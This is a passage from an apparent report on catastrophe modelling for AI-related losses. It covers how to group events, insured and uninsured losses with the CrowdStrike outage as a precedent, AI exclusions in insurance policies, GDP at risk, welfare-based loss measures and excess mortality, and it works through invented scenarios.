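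Insurers pay only $2 billion of D's loss. Suppose one insurer bears all of it and has a $50 million retention for each loss occurrence. If D counts as one occurrence, reinsurers pay up to $1.95 billion. If it is split into about 104 weekly occurrences of $19 million each, they pay nothing because each loss is below the retention. The grouping alone can therefore make the insurer's net loss forty times as large.

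The weekly version also changes the exceedance curve. D would no longer contribute to the rate of insured losses of at least $2 billion, which would fall from 0.173 to 0.123 a year. The distortion would be worse if a simulation scattered the weekly pieces independently through time. It would average about 5.2 pieces a year, so almost every year would have some loss from D, and a year with $5 billion of economic loss would be practically impossible. Because all the pieces actually come from the same fault, about 86% of years should contain no loss from D, and the bad years should cluster.

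This assumes that D counts as a catastrophe. A single faulty update might count, but gradual adoption of a bad system looks more like a state of affairs. Foxton thought his guidance would usually exclude states of affairs. Menzies doubts this, because some very long-term ones also have an identifiable beginning and end.

### Three ways to handle slow harm

A modeller can group losses by root cause, with no time limit. D then enters the event set as a single $10 billion event, however long the harm takes to appear. This works well when investigators can trace the harm to one defect, but it fails when a loss has two causes. If D's fault arrived through a defective update, the same $10 billion could appear under both A and D, and the modeller would need a rule that assigns it to one of them. Someone could also count each new version of the software as a separate root cause. If the developer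 issues a version every three months and each still has the fault, D could become eight events of $1.25 billion each. Waksman's treatment of repeated restrictions suggests a good rule for this case, which is that a version that leaves the fault in place doesn't start a new event.

Another option is to report the aggregate annual curve, which adds up all the losses in a year, however they are grouped. But D lasts longer than a year, so no single year shows its full $10 billion loss. It adds $5 billion to each of two years if it starts on 1 January, or $2.5 billion, $5 billion and $2.5 billion to three successive years if it starts on 1 July. The modeller can avoid this by assigning the entire loss to the year in which it first occurs, as insurers do under many policies, but must then remove it from later years. Otherwise, when one update hits everyone at the start, the model counts $10 billion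 in the first year and another $5 billion in the second. A regulator looking at a $20 billion year on the aggregate curve also couldn't tell whether the loss came from one defective update or from dozens of unconnected failures.

The third approach is to model D as a harmful state, with a start, a yearly cost and an end. The average annual loss is the rate at which such states start, multiplied by their average duration and yearly cost. For D, that is 0.05 × 2 × $5 billion, or $500 million, the same as before. This approach lets the duration vary. Suppose the chance of someone discovering and stopping the fault is constant over time, and the average duration is still two years. About 8% of these states would then last more than five years and cost at least $25 billion. Losses of that size would start roughly once in 244 years, but a model with a fixed $10 billion loss could never produce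 them. Modeling the duration also puts a value on early detection, since halving the average duration would halve the average annual loss.

Most catastrophe models simulate each year separately, which makes it easy to miscount the loss from a state. If every simulated year begins with no faulty systems in use, the model drops any harm that continues past 31 December. A D that starts at a random time in the year does damage for six months, on average, before the year ends, so the model would count $2.5 billion of its $10 billion and report an average annual loss of $125 million instead of $500 million. A model can also overcount by recording a new $10 billion event in every calendar year when the state is active. A D that starts in July touches three calendar years and would appear as $30 billion. If a repair fails and the harm resumes after a month, the modeller also has to decide whether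 to count one state or two.

An insurer estimating what its reinsurers will pay must apply the wording of its contract, even where the result is odd. Governments and safety regulators can choose how to define an event. They would do best to model harm like D as a state, using the root cause to identify when it starts. The same approach suits event E, where the damage depends on how long control is lost. It requires a simulation that covers several years at a time and an estimate of how long a fault can go unnoticed. Hurricane models offer no precedent for that estimate.

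## Insured loss and what it leaves out

The policies an insurer sold and the reinsurance it bought both reduce how much of a disaster's damage becomes the insurer's loss. Event A, the defective model update, shows how much each can reduce that loss.

### From ground-up loss to net loss

Suppose the update hits 1,000 companies and costs each of them $20 million. The ground-up loss, before any insurance terms apply, is $20 billion. Only 300 of the companies are insured for it. Under each policy, the company pays the first $5 million (the retention) and the insurer pays up to $10 million of the rest (the limit). Each of the 300 therefore collects $10 million, and the gross loss is $3 billion. Splitting that $3 billion evenly over all 1,000 companies, as in the earlier example about counting events, gives the same total but shows each company collecting $3 million, when 700 of them collect nothing.

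For simplicity, this example treats the insurers as one company, with reinsurance that pays up to $1.5 billion of its losses above $1 billion. The company pays the first $1 billion, and its reinsurers pay the next $1.5 billion. The company also pays the last $500 million, which is above the reinsurance limit, so its net loss is $1.5 billion.

The protection gap is the economic loss that insurance does not pay. Here it is $17 billion, or 85% of the total. The 700 companies without cover bear $14 billion of it, and the other 300 bear $1.5 billion in retentions and $1.5 billion above their limits. Raising the limits to $15 million would cut the gap only to 77.5%, while selling the original policy to all 1,000 companies would cut it to 50%.

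The three figures don't rise and fall together when the same 1,000 companies lose more or less than $20 million each.

| Loss per company | Ground-up loss | Gross loss | Net loss | Protection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $5bn | $0 | $0 | 100% |
| $10m | $10bn | $1.5bn | $1bn | 85% |
| $20m | $20bn | $3bn | $1.5bn | 85% |
| $40m | $40bn | $3bn | $1.5bn | 92.5% |

Going from $20 billion of damage to $40 billion costs the insurer nothing, because every claim has already reached its limit.

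### The CrowdStrike outage

One of the closest real precedents for event A is the outage of 19 July 2024, when a defective update to CrowdStrike's security software put about 8.5 million Windows devices into a loop of crashes and restarts (Cappelletti, *CrowdStrike Disruption*, 2024). Five days later, Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected cyber policies to cover no more than 10% to 20% of that loss, because many of the companies had large retentions and limits that were low relative to their potential outage losses. The protection gap would then be 80% to 90%, a range that includes the invented 85%.

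Parametrix counted 125 affected companies, and their average loss by industry ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Under event A's policy terms, a manufacturer with the average loss would collect $1 million, or 17% of its loss, while an airline with the average loss would collect $10 million, or 7%.

Other firms soon published their own estimates of the insured loss. *CrowdStrike outage will cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in damages* (Gorelick, 2024) reported figures from Guy Carpenter and CyberCube. The trade site Artemis reported a range from Coalition, a cyber insurer, and Carrier Management (2024) reported the minimum that Verisk's Property Claim Services unit expected after surveying the market.

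| Estimate by | Insured loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $540m to $1.08bn | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| Guy Carpenter | $300m to $1bn | Insured losses overall |
| CyberCube | $400m to $1.5bn | Standalone cyber insurance |
| Coalition | $270m or less, up to $960m | US cyber insurance |
| Property Claim Services | At least $250m | Cyber cover, standalone or part of a blended programme |

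Most of these estimates include claims from companies outside the Fortune 500, so they can't all be divided by $5.4 billion to get an insured share. Cappelletti also quotes an outlier, a preliminary Fitch Ratings estimate of global insured losses in the "mid-to-high single digit" billions. That is about as much as Parametrix estimated the Fortune 500 had lost in total.

All of these were forecasts, and no public total of settled claims had turned up by early October 2026. The best substitute is Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*, in which people in the cyber insurance industry called the financial impact negligible. Their description makes the Fitch figure look far too high, but it doesn't include a loss amount, and the 10% to 20% range remains an early guess.

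The insured share was low partly for reasons that have little to do with the size of the damage. Cappelletti explains that some cyber policies cover only malicious acts, and the update was a mistake. Ordinary business-interruption insurance usually requires physical damage to the company's property. Policies that do cover system failure typically have a waiting period that excludes losses from the first 4 to 12 hours, and a fix was public within 12 hours. If a company loses $1 million an hour for 10 hours, $6 million of its loss can count towards a claim under a 4-hour waiting period, but none of it can under a 12-hour one.

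A company that sues its supplier may not recover much of its loss. Delta Air Lines claimed losses of $500 million, and CrowdStrike contended that it owed Delta less than $10 million. If CrowdStrike is right, a model of its legal liability would include less than 2% of the loss Delta claimed.

Insurers bore a little under half of the world's natural-disaster losses in 2025, according to the reinsurer Munich Re. A hurricane modeller who reports only insured loss therefore leaves out a lot. An AI modeller who did the same would probably leave out more, because insurance covers natural disasters much better than AI catastrophes.

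### How wording changes the insured share

Most of the insurance that might pay for an AI loss doesn't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, explains that RAND sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them, and those that do neither. The silent group, which RAND identified by elimination, is the largest.

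The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) attributes the same figure to a report from AIUC, so both articles may be citing a single estimate. PYMNTS adds that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

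Insurance policies that don't mention AI can still pay for losses it causes. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that general or product liability insurance often covers a self-driving car accident, and that cyber or property policies may cover the disruption when an AI logistics platform fails. Jones Day advises policyholders, so it has an interest in reading the policies generously. An insurer might read the same words differently, so a modeller has to estimate how likely the policyholder is to win a coverage dispute.

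The effect of that probability depends on whether the coverage disputes are decided together or independently. Suppose the 300 policies in event A are silent, all use the same wording, and have a 60% chance of covering the loss. The average gross loss is then $1.8 billion. If one court ruling settles the question for every policy, insurers will pay either $3 billion or nothing, and the yearly rate of insured losses of at least $3 billion falls from 0.123 to 0.083. A modeller who treated the 300 disputes as independent would get a loss of almost exactly $1.8 billion every time event A occurred, and the rate would fall to 0.023. RAND identifies a related risk called legal shock, where one ruling or enforcement action makes a common AI practice grounds for claims against many companies at once.

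Some policies that did not mention AI now exclude it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk business that writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three of them, all for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes only the personal and advertising injury cover, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

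The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports that there had been none in mid-2025. These are records of filings, though, and an insurer can file an exclusion without putting it in anyone's policy. AIG told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that it adopts the standard forms automatically. RAND has no data on how many insurers use these exclusions, and the Verisk executive who helped write them told Insurance Journal that he didn't know either.

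Small differences in wording can change how much an exclusion removes from coverage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss with broader exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output, which may reach losses only incidentally linked to AI. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one cost estimate on a job. The exclusion could apply if that estimate contributes to a later claim. Hamilton Insurance Group has gone further by excluding claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI, according to the blog Policyholder Pulse.

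*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It marked the ISO exclusions as removing cover for only three of the threats, because it counted only what the public wording directly captured. The paper warned that these exclusions probably reached further. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley, for policies that cover executives and professional errors, removed cover for 39 of the threats.

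A modeller should check each event against the exclusion wording instead of cutting every insured loss by the same percentage. ISO's exclusions might have little effect on the insured loss from event A, where the damage is mostly lost revenue. They could have a large effect for C if people injured by the pathogen sue a company whose generative AI helped make it. For D, the effect could depend on whether the faulty decision systems count as generative AI. Hindustan Times reports that Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

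Some insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI, but the limits are low. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Leung and colleagues list limits of $50 million for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla, both specialists in AI cover. The chief executive of Testudo, which also insures AI risks, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells that much. Bloomberg Law adds that some policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain.

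Leung and colleagues found express cover in 53% of the cases where an insurer had taken any visible position. This figure is not directly comparable with Aon's 90% because their study counted combinations of threats and products, not dollars, so a small specialist policy could carry as much weight as an entire line of business. They also relied on insurers' marketing, which they say makes the 53% an upper bound.

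None of the 26 products covers the losses that accumulate across many insurers when one widely used model fails. Low limits are a sensible defence against such losses. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, recommends narrow cover and conservative limits for AI. If insurers follow his advice, they will pay a smaller share of the losses from the worst events, so insured loss will be least informative about those events.

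### When the curve improves and the harm stays the same

Suppose insurers add AI exclusions to their cyber policies at the next renewal. The insured loss from A falls from $3 billion to $300 million, and the insured loss from B, the AI-enabled malware, falls from $40 billion to $10 billion. The frequencies and the damage stay the same.

| Result | Before the exclusions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss of at least $20bn | Once in 43 years | Once in 333 years |
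| 200-year insured loss from a single event | $40bn | $10bn |
| Average annual insured loss | $1.42bn | $0.55bn |
| Average annual economic loss | $23.5bn | $23.5bn |
| Average annual uninsured loss | $22.08bn | $22.95bn |

The insurers' risk has fallen, so they can hold less capital against it. But businesses and households now bear an extra $870 million a year on average, and a treasury that looked only at insured losses would miss this. It could also mistake wider insurance cover for higher risk. If the 700 uninsured companies in event A all bought cover, the insured loss would rise from $3 billion to $10 billion, and the curve would look worse even though more victims had protection.

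Exclusions could also change the harm itself. Companies without cover may be more careful with AI, or use less of it. But they also lose an insurer that might have required safeguards, and they may recover more slowly after a disaster, with wider economic effects. Insurers and brokers disagree about whether exclusions help. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. Verisk's Joe Lam argues that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse the risk altogether. A modeller who expects any of these effects should adjust the frequencies or the ground-up losses and state each adjustment as a separate assumption.

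### Why to keep the ground-up loss

Insured loss is checked more strictly than broader measures. A contract fixes what the insurer owes, the policyholder has to document the loss, and the insurer has a reason to challenge it. Auditors then check the insurer's accounts, and regulators use those accounts to judge whether the insurer can survive a bad year. Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate will not go through comparable checks.

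AI weakens this advantage somewhat, because insurers can't always tell which claims involve it. Allianz Commercial, an insurer that tracks AI claims worth millions of euros, says some AI losses are recorded as cyber, product liability or crime claims, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). The total of confirmed AI claims therefore probably understates even what insurers have paid for AI losses.

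Even a modeller who reports only net loss should first calculate the ground-up loss and keep it company by company, because the gross loss depends on how the total is spread. If half the companies in event A lost $40 million each and the rest lost nothing, the ground-up loss would still be $20 billion. But if half of the insured companies were among those hit, they would make only 150 claims, and the gross loss would be $1.5 billion. The stored record should also include the type of damage, how many hours it lasted, whether someone caused it deliberately, and what kind of AI was involved, because coverage under the policy wording depends on all of these.

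When insurers change their policies, the modeller can apply the new terms to the stored losses and rerun only the financial module. A modeller who had kept only A's net loss of $1.5 billion could not do this, because the net loss would be the same even if the update had done $40 billion of damage.

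## Total economic loss and loss of welfare

Even a complete record of ground-up losses covers only the companies and people an event hits directly. If an AI failure shuts down a payments network, shops that never used the AI lose sales too, and their staff may lose wages. To estimate total economic loss, a modeller has to follow these effects through the economy without counting any loss twice.

Economists measure the damage in four ways, which overlap.

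| Measure | What it counts | What it overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed assets | The cost of replacing buildings, machines and data | The income those assets would have earned |
| Direct business losses | Income lost by the companies hit | Lost output, which already includes much of it |
| Lost output | The fall in what the whole economy produces, including knock-on effects | Both of the measures above |
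| Lost welfare | How much worse off people are | All three, restated by their effect on people |

Suppose a factory would earn $8 million a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 8%, that income is worth $100 million today, so a buyer would pay that much for the factory. If a fire destroys it and nobody rebuilds, the loss is $100 million. A modeller can get that figure from the factory's price or from its future income, but adding the two gives $200 million, twice the real loss. If the owner immediately spends $100 million on rebuilding and reopens after a year, the loss is the $100 million plus one year's income, or about $107 million in today's money. Income after the reopening isn't lost, because the new factory earns it.

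Adding up lost sales causes a similar error. If a carmaker loses $100 million of sales, and its parts supplier loses the $60 million the carmaker would have spent on parts, the economy has lost $100 million of output, not $160 million. Competitors may also gain some of the lost business. In event A, the defective model update, the 1,000 companies lost $20 billion. If their competitors gained $5 billion from the outage, the economy would have lost only $15 billion.

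### GDP at risk

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a period. GDP at risk is how much GDP an economy would lose in a disaster, usually over five years. The best-known figures come from the London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which have published scenarios for several global disasters.

As Lloyd's explains, the model starts from a baseline forecast of GDP without the disaster. The modellers then estimate GDP with the disaster and add up the gap over five years:

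GDP at risk = (Y₁ − Y₁*) + (Y₂ − Y₂*) + … + (Y₅ − Y₅*)

Y is baseline GDP in each year and Y* is GDP after the disaster. Suppose baseline world GDP is $130 trillion a year, and a disaster cuts it by 2% in the first year, 1% in the second and 0.5% in the third, and GDP then recovers fully. The GDP at risk is $2.6 trillion + $1.3 trillion + $0.65 trillion = $4.55 trillion, or 0.7% of baseline GDP over five years.

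The modellers do this for three severities (major, severe and extreme), give each a probability, and calculate the probability-weighted average loss. In the Lloyd's (2023) cyber scenario, an attack disrupts a major financial payments system. The five-year loss ranges from $2.2 trillion in the major version to $16 trillion in the extreme version, with an average of $3.5 trillion. The average is close to the bottom of the range because the major version has 84% of the total probability. Working backwards from the average suggests a loss of about $9 trillion for the severe version.

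The pandemic scenario is much worse. Lloyd's (2024) puts the average loss at $13.6 trillion and the range at $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, or 1.1% to 6.4% of global GDP. *Counting the economic cost*, also from Lloyd's, covers a third scenario, a long economic stagnation.

| Scenario | Least severe | Average | Most severe | Expected loss | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on payments | $2.2trn | $3.5trn | $16trn | $140bn | 4.0% |
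| Pandemic | $7.3trn | $13.6trn | $41.7trn | $396bn | 2.9% |
| Economic stagnation | $4.6trn | $5.2trn | $17trn | $62bn | 1.2% |

The average is the loss if the disaster happens. The expected loss is that average multiplied by the probability of the disaster, so dividing the expected loss by the average gives the probability in the last column. Event C in the invented event set, the AI-assisted pathogen release, costs $5 trillion, less than the mildest Lloyd's pandemic scenario.

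Lloyd's is unclear about what period its probabilities cover. It says they apply to the next five years, but describes the major cyberattack, with a probability of 3.32%, as a 1-in-30-year event. An event that happens once in 30 years has a probability of about 3.3% in one year and about 15% in five. The Lloyd's glossary also gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. The cyber scenario costs an average of $140 billion a year if the probabilities are annual, or $28 billion a year if they cover five years. Anyone who uses these figures in an AI model should ask Lloyd's which period is right.

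A modeller should also check whether the regional losses can be added up. In some Lloyd's scenarios, a single event spreads around the world, and the global loss is the sum of the regional ones. In others, such as a volcanic eruption, Lloyd's estimates each country's loss as if the eruption happened there, so the sum would be the loss from dozens of simultaneous eruptions. A flaw in a widely used AI model would be the first kind of scenario, and an accident at a single AI-run chemical plant would be the second.

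GDP at risk includes knock-on effects that insured and ground-up losses leave out, and it allows comparisons between very different disasters. But it excludes losses after the fifth year, and it is a poor measure of deaths. In the pandemic scenario, Lloyd's attributes the economic damage mainly to lockdowns and travel restrictions, so a pandemic that killed more people but led to fewer restrictions could have a lower GDP at risk.

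### Could $100 billion of damage erase trillions?

Trout and colleagues warn that about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars, measured as five-year US GDP at risk. They suggest that insurers might withdraw cover, companies might stop adopting AI, regulators might clamp down, and investors might pull out. They cite two older cyber scenarios from Cambridge and the economic effects of the September 11 attacks as support.

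The total cost of 9/11 was an estimated $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $42 billion for property and $14 billion for loss of life (under $5 million for each of the roughly 3,000 people killed). The other $94 billion amounts to about $1.70 for each dollar of direct damage to property and life. At the same ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to about $170 billion of lost output. A $3 trillion loss of output from the same damage would require a ratio of 30, about 18 times as high.

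Other estimates for 9/11 don't close this gap. *Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks* (Rose and Blomberg, 2011) summarizes the work of eight modelling teams. Most put the GDP loss between $35 billion and $109 billion in 2006 dollars, compared with $22.7 billion of property damage. One team's upper bound of $549 billion, more than 20 times the property damage, could support the claim, but the team got it by attributing the whole of a recession that was already under way to the attacks. Its lower bound, which attributed the entire loss to the recession, was zero.

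The 9/11 evidence shows that fear can cost more than destruction. In one model that Rose and Blomberg describe, people's reluctance to fly and travel accounted for over 80% of the lost GDP. The dollar amounts for that model are less reliable, because its parts add up to $136 billion but the paper's summary of results gives $109 billion.

The evidence for the insurance mechanism is weaker. That model attributes most of the loss to travellers' behaviour and doesn't separate out the effect of insurers withdrawing cover.

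An AI disaster could still have a higher ratio than 9/11. After the attacks, the Federal Reserve put $100 billion into the banking system and cut interest rates, which probably reduced the losses. About 95% of the more than 1,100 businesses around the World Trade Center also relocated fairly quickly, which cut their direct losses from a potential $43 billion to $12 billion. They could relocate because most offices elsewhere were undamaged. Companies that relied on a faulty AI model could switch to another provider, but if thousands switched on the same day, the other providers might not have enough computing capacity.

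AI is also more important to financial markets than the World Trade Center was. Trout and colleagues report that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the returns since ChatGPT's launch on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A disaster that made investors lose faith in AI could therefore cause a crash. But if AI shares were already overpriced, some of the crash would have happened anyway, and a modeller would have trouble separating those losses from the disaster's, just as the team studying 9/11 couldn't separate its effects from the recession's.

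The Lloyd's cyber scenario shows that losses of this size are at least conceivable. It gives an average US loss of $1.1 trillion, and the US loss in the extreme version would be about $5 trillion if the US share stayed the same. But these figures come from a model, and Lloyd's doesn't say how much direct damage leads to them, so they can't confirm a ratio of 30. A loss of several trillion dollars is a reasonable extreme scenario to test, but a ratio of 30 is not suitable as the standard multiplier for an AI event set.

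### Whether forgone AI benefits count as a loss

Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline. Trout and colleagues count stalled AI adoption as lost GDP, and they cite an IMF estimate that AI will raise US GDP by up to 5.4% over ten years. Suppose the baseline includes this gain, spread evenly over the decade, on top of a $30 trillion economy growing at 2% a year. If a disaster stopped all further AI gains for five years, GDP at risk would be about $2.6 trillion, even though the economy would keep growing at 2% a year. Most of the "several trillion" could therefore be forgone growth.

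That would be a real loss to a treasury that had budgeted for the extra tax revenue, or to a patient waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to discover. But it is different from people losing income they already have, and the estimate is only as reliable as the forecast. If the IMF figure were half as large, the estimated loss would also halve for the same disaster.

A model that counts forgone benefits should also count the harm that slower adoption prevents. Suppose a five-year freeze halved the frequencies of all six invented events. In GDP terms, it would prevent an average of about $12 billion a year in losses from events A to E but forgo roughly $520 billion a year in growth. Halving the frequency of F, human extinction, would also prevent 410,000 expected deaths a year, which the GDP figures don't include. A model should therefore report the loss against two baselines, one with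 the expected AI gains and one without, so that readers can see how much of the loss depends on the forecast of those gains.

### Temporary and permanent losses

Five-year GDP at risk can't distinguish a loss that ends after five years from one that lasts forever. A consumption-equivalent loss can. It is the constant percentage cut in consumption, starting now and never ending, that would lower welfare as much as the catastrophe does. If C is consumption without the catastrophe, C* is consumption with it, u is the welfare people get from consumption, and β is the weight on each later year relative to the one before, the loss x is the number that solves

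Σ βᵗ u((1 − x)Cₜ) = Σ βᵗ u(Cₜ*)

A common choice for u is the logarithm, which means that a 10% cut does the same harm to a rich person as to a poor one. If consumption falls by a share d for T years and then recovers fully, and people discount future welfare at a rate δ, the equation becomes

ln(1 − x) = (1 − e^(−δT)) × ln(1 − d)

With a discount rate of 2%, the next five years have 9.5% of the total weight, because 1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.095. If consumption falls by 10% for those five years, we multiply this weight by ln(0.9) = −0.105 to get −0.010, so x is about 1.0%. If the fall is permanent, all years count and x is 10%. The permanent loss is about ten times as bad, but if output falls in line with consumption, both losses have the same five-year GDP at risk.

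For comparison, Barlevy (2005) recounts that the economist Robert Lucas thought the ordinary ups and downs of the US economy were unlikely to cost more than 0.1% of consumption, though later authors challenged his calculation. Event C's $5 trillion loss is about 0.8% of world GDP over five years, which is equivalent to a constant loss of about 0.07%, lower than Lucas's figure. The result is very small for an event that kills 5 million people because the formula uses only total consumption, so deaths need a separate measure.

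Raising the discount rate to 8% makes the five-year fall equivalent to a constant loss of 3.4% instead of 1.0%, because the near future gets more weight. Blomberg and Hess (2009), in *Estimating the Macroeconomic Consequence of 9/11*, estimated that the attacks cut US GDP growth by about 0.5 percentage points, or $60 billion. Rose and Blomberg report that the same work put the welfare cost at about $80 billion. That welfare estimate used an 8% discount rate.

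The choice of u matters more for deep losses. Economists often use a function whose relative risk aversion parameter controls how much more a dollar matters to people when they are poor. The logarithm corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 1. If baseline consumption is constant and halves for five years, the equivalent constant loss at a 2% discount rate is 6.4% with the logarithm and 8.7% with a relative risk aversion of 2. In an extinction, consumption falls to zero and the logarithm becomes minus infinity, so the formula gives no useful answer for F. This difficulty is related to Martin Weitzman's theorem on extreme risks.

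### From an event to a fall in output

All of these measures need an estimate of how far output falls and for how long. Climate economists use a damage function to convert a rise in global temperature into a lost share of output. In recent versions of DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model, the lost share rises with the square of the warming. With a made-up coefficient of 0.3%, 2 degrees of warming would reduce output by 0.3% × 2², or 1.2%, and 4 degrees would reduce it by 4.8%. Some later studies estimate losses several times as large as those in DICE, partly because they allow for the possibility that a hot year reduces output long afterwards.

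Economists disagree this much even though temperature is a convenient variable. Weather stations measure it everywhere, it has varied in the past, and one global average summarizes it reasonably well. AI has no equivalent variable. A measure of AI capability doesn't serve the same purpose, because a more capable model can raise output as well as do more damage, and the measure doesn't show whether anything has gone wrong.

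It would be better to give each kind of event its own damage function. For A, the modeller could multiply daily output by the share that relies on the faulty model, the fraction of that share lost, and the number of days the loss lasts. World GDP of $130 trillion a year is about $356 billion a day. If 5% of it relies on the model and half of that stops for two days, the loss is about $18 billion, close to A's $20 billion. For C, the inputs would be infections and weeks of restrictions. For E, the reversible loss of control over infrastructure, they would be the share of infrastructure affected and how long people take to regain control.

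This makes the weak points easier to find. Past outages give some guide to how long one might last, but the share of output that relies on one AI model is mostly a guess. Some effects also won't be proportional to the length of the outage. A hospital may manage for two days without its scheduling system but be in serious trouble after two weeks, so multiplying the first day's loss by 14 would understate the damage.

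### Why large catastrophes can't be valued one at a time

A government might use these losses to decide which catastrophes to prevent. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that comparing the benefit of preventing each catastrophe with its cost, and paying whenever the benefit is larger, can fail when the catastrophes are large enough to change how rich society is.

In one of their examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, each would halve consumption, and relative risk aversion is 2. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent one, but only 60%, not 80%, to prevent both. Paying for the first makes people poorer, so giving up each further dollar reduces their welfare more. Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Preventing either one alone is worthwhile, because 40% is more than 35%. But once society has prevented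 one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, less than it costs, so society does best by preventing exactly one.

Starting with the worst catastrophe can also be a mistake. In another example, society would pay up to 50% of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe and up to 37.5% to prevent each of two others. Preventing the first costs 33% of consumption, and preventing each of the others costs 20%. Society should prevent the first if it can prevent only one, but if it can prevent any combination, it should prevent the other two and not the first.

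Martin and Pindyck summarize the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". They convert willingness to pay into a benefit B and the cost of prevention into a cost K, both measured as percentage changes in welfare. Society should then choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of all the (1 + K)s)

With logarithmic utility, though, the problem disappears, and society should prevent every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost. A modeller who chose the logarithm to simplify the consumption-equivalent loss would also rule out the problem by assumption. The choice needs justification because it sets risk aversion to 1, while Martin and Pindyck note that economists usually put it between 2 and 5, or even higher.

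These results matter less for A, B, D and E, which are all small compared with the world economy, so it is fine to add up their average annual losses. The results matter more for a government deciding how much to spend on preventing engineered pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and the worst AI disasters. Even small projects can add up to a large share of consumption if there are enough of them.

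The paper also shows that, with risk aversion above 1, halving the frequency of a catastrophe is worth more than half as much as eliminating it. A modeller who assigned half the value of elimination to a safety measure that halves the frequency would undervalue the measure.

### When GDP rises and people lose

In most disasters, output and people's incomes fall together, so lost GDP is a fair guide to the economic harm. With AI, incomes could fall without output falling, because the technology that causes the harm may also increase output.

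Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 of GDP and owners of capital earn $40. AI then raises GDP to $110, but wages fall to $48 and owners' income rises to $62. GDP at risk would show a $10 gain, and a consumption-equivalent loss calculated from average consumption would also show a gain. But workers have lost 20% of their income, and if the change is permanent, their consumption-equivalent loss could be as high as 20%. To show this, the modeller has to calculate the result for each group separately, and needs equity weights to combine the groups into one number.

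GDP also counts spending that people wish they didn't need. Rose and Blomberg conclude that anti-terrorism measures after 9/11, at home and abroad, cost more than the direct damage. They count this spending as part of the cost of the attacks, but much of it adds to GDP in the national accounts. If companies spent $100 billion on new security after event B, the AI-enabled malware, GDP could rise while people were no safer than before the attack.

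GDP at risk can stay in use for A or B despite this objection, because the main economic harm there is lost business. The objection is much more serious for a version of E in which AI systems run power grids and ports well, but without human direction. Output might never fall below the baseline. GDP at risk would then be zero, even though people had lost control of the infrastructure they depend on.

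## Counting deaths, illness and injury

The 5 million deaths in event C, the AI-assisted pathogen release, barely affect a consumption-equivalent loss, so a modeller who wants to capture them has to count them separately. Counting them is difficult because nobody keeps a complete list of the dead in a large disaster, and many deaths have more than one cause.

### Excess mortality

Excess mortality is the number of deaths beyond those expected without the event. It includes deaths that no doctor attributed to the event, such as that of a heart patient who couldn't get a hospital bed. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, while countries reported 7.0 million Covid-19 deaths.

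Excess mortality is a net figure. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, lists its components: deaths from the virus, deaths from overstretched medical care, and changes in deaths from other diseases, accidents, violence and extremes such as heatwaves. Some of these changes can be negative. For example, measures against Covid-19 also stopped people catching influenza. An AI failure that kept cars off the road for a month could similarly reduce road deaths, and the net figure would then understate the number of people the failure killed in other ways.

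The expected number of deaths is called the baseline, and someone has to estimate it. The estimates that Madden uses come from a simple regression, fitted separately for each country and age group:

deaths in week t of year Y = αₜ + βY + error

Here αₜ is the usual level for that week, which allows for deadlier winters, and β is the trend from year to year. Suppose deaths in a given week rose steadily from 1,000 in 2015 to 1,080 in 2019. The trend reaches 1,100 in 2020, so if 1,400 people die that week, the excess is 300. Using the average of the five earlier years, 1,040, would instead give an excess of 360, a fifth more.

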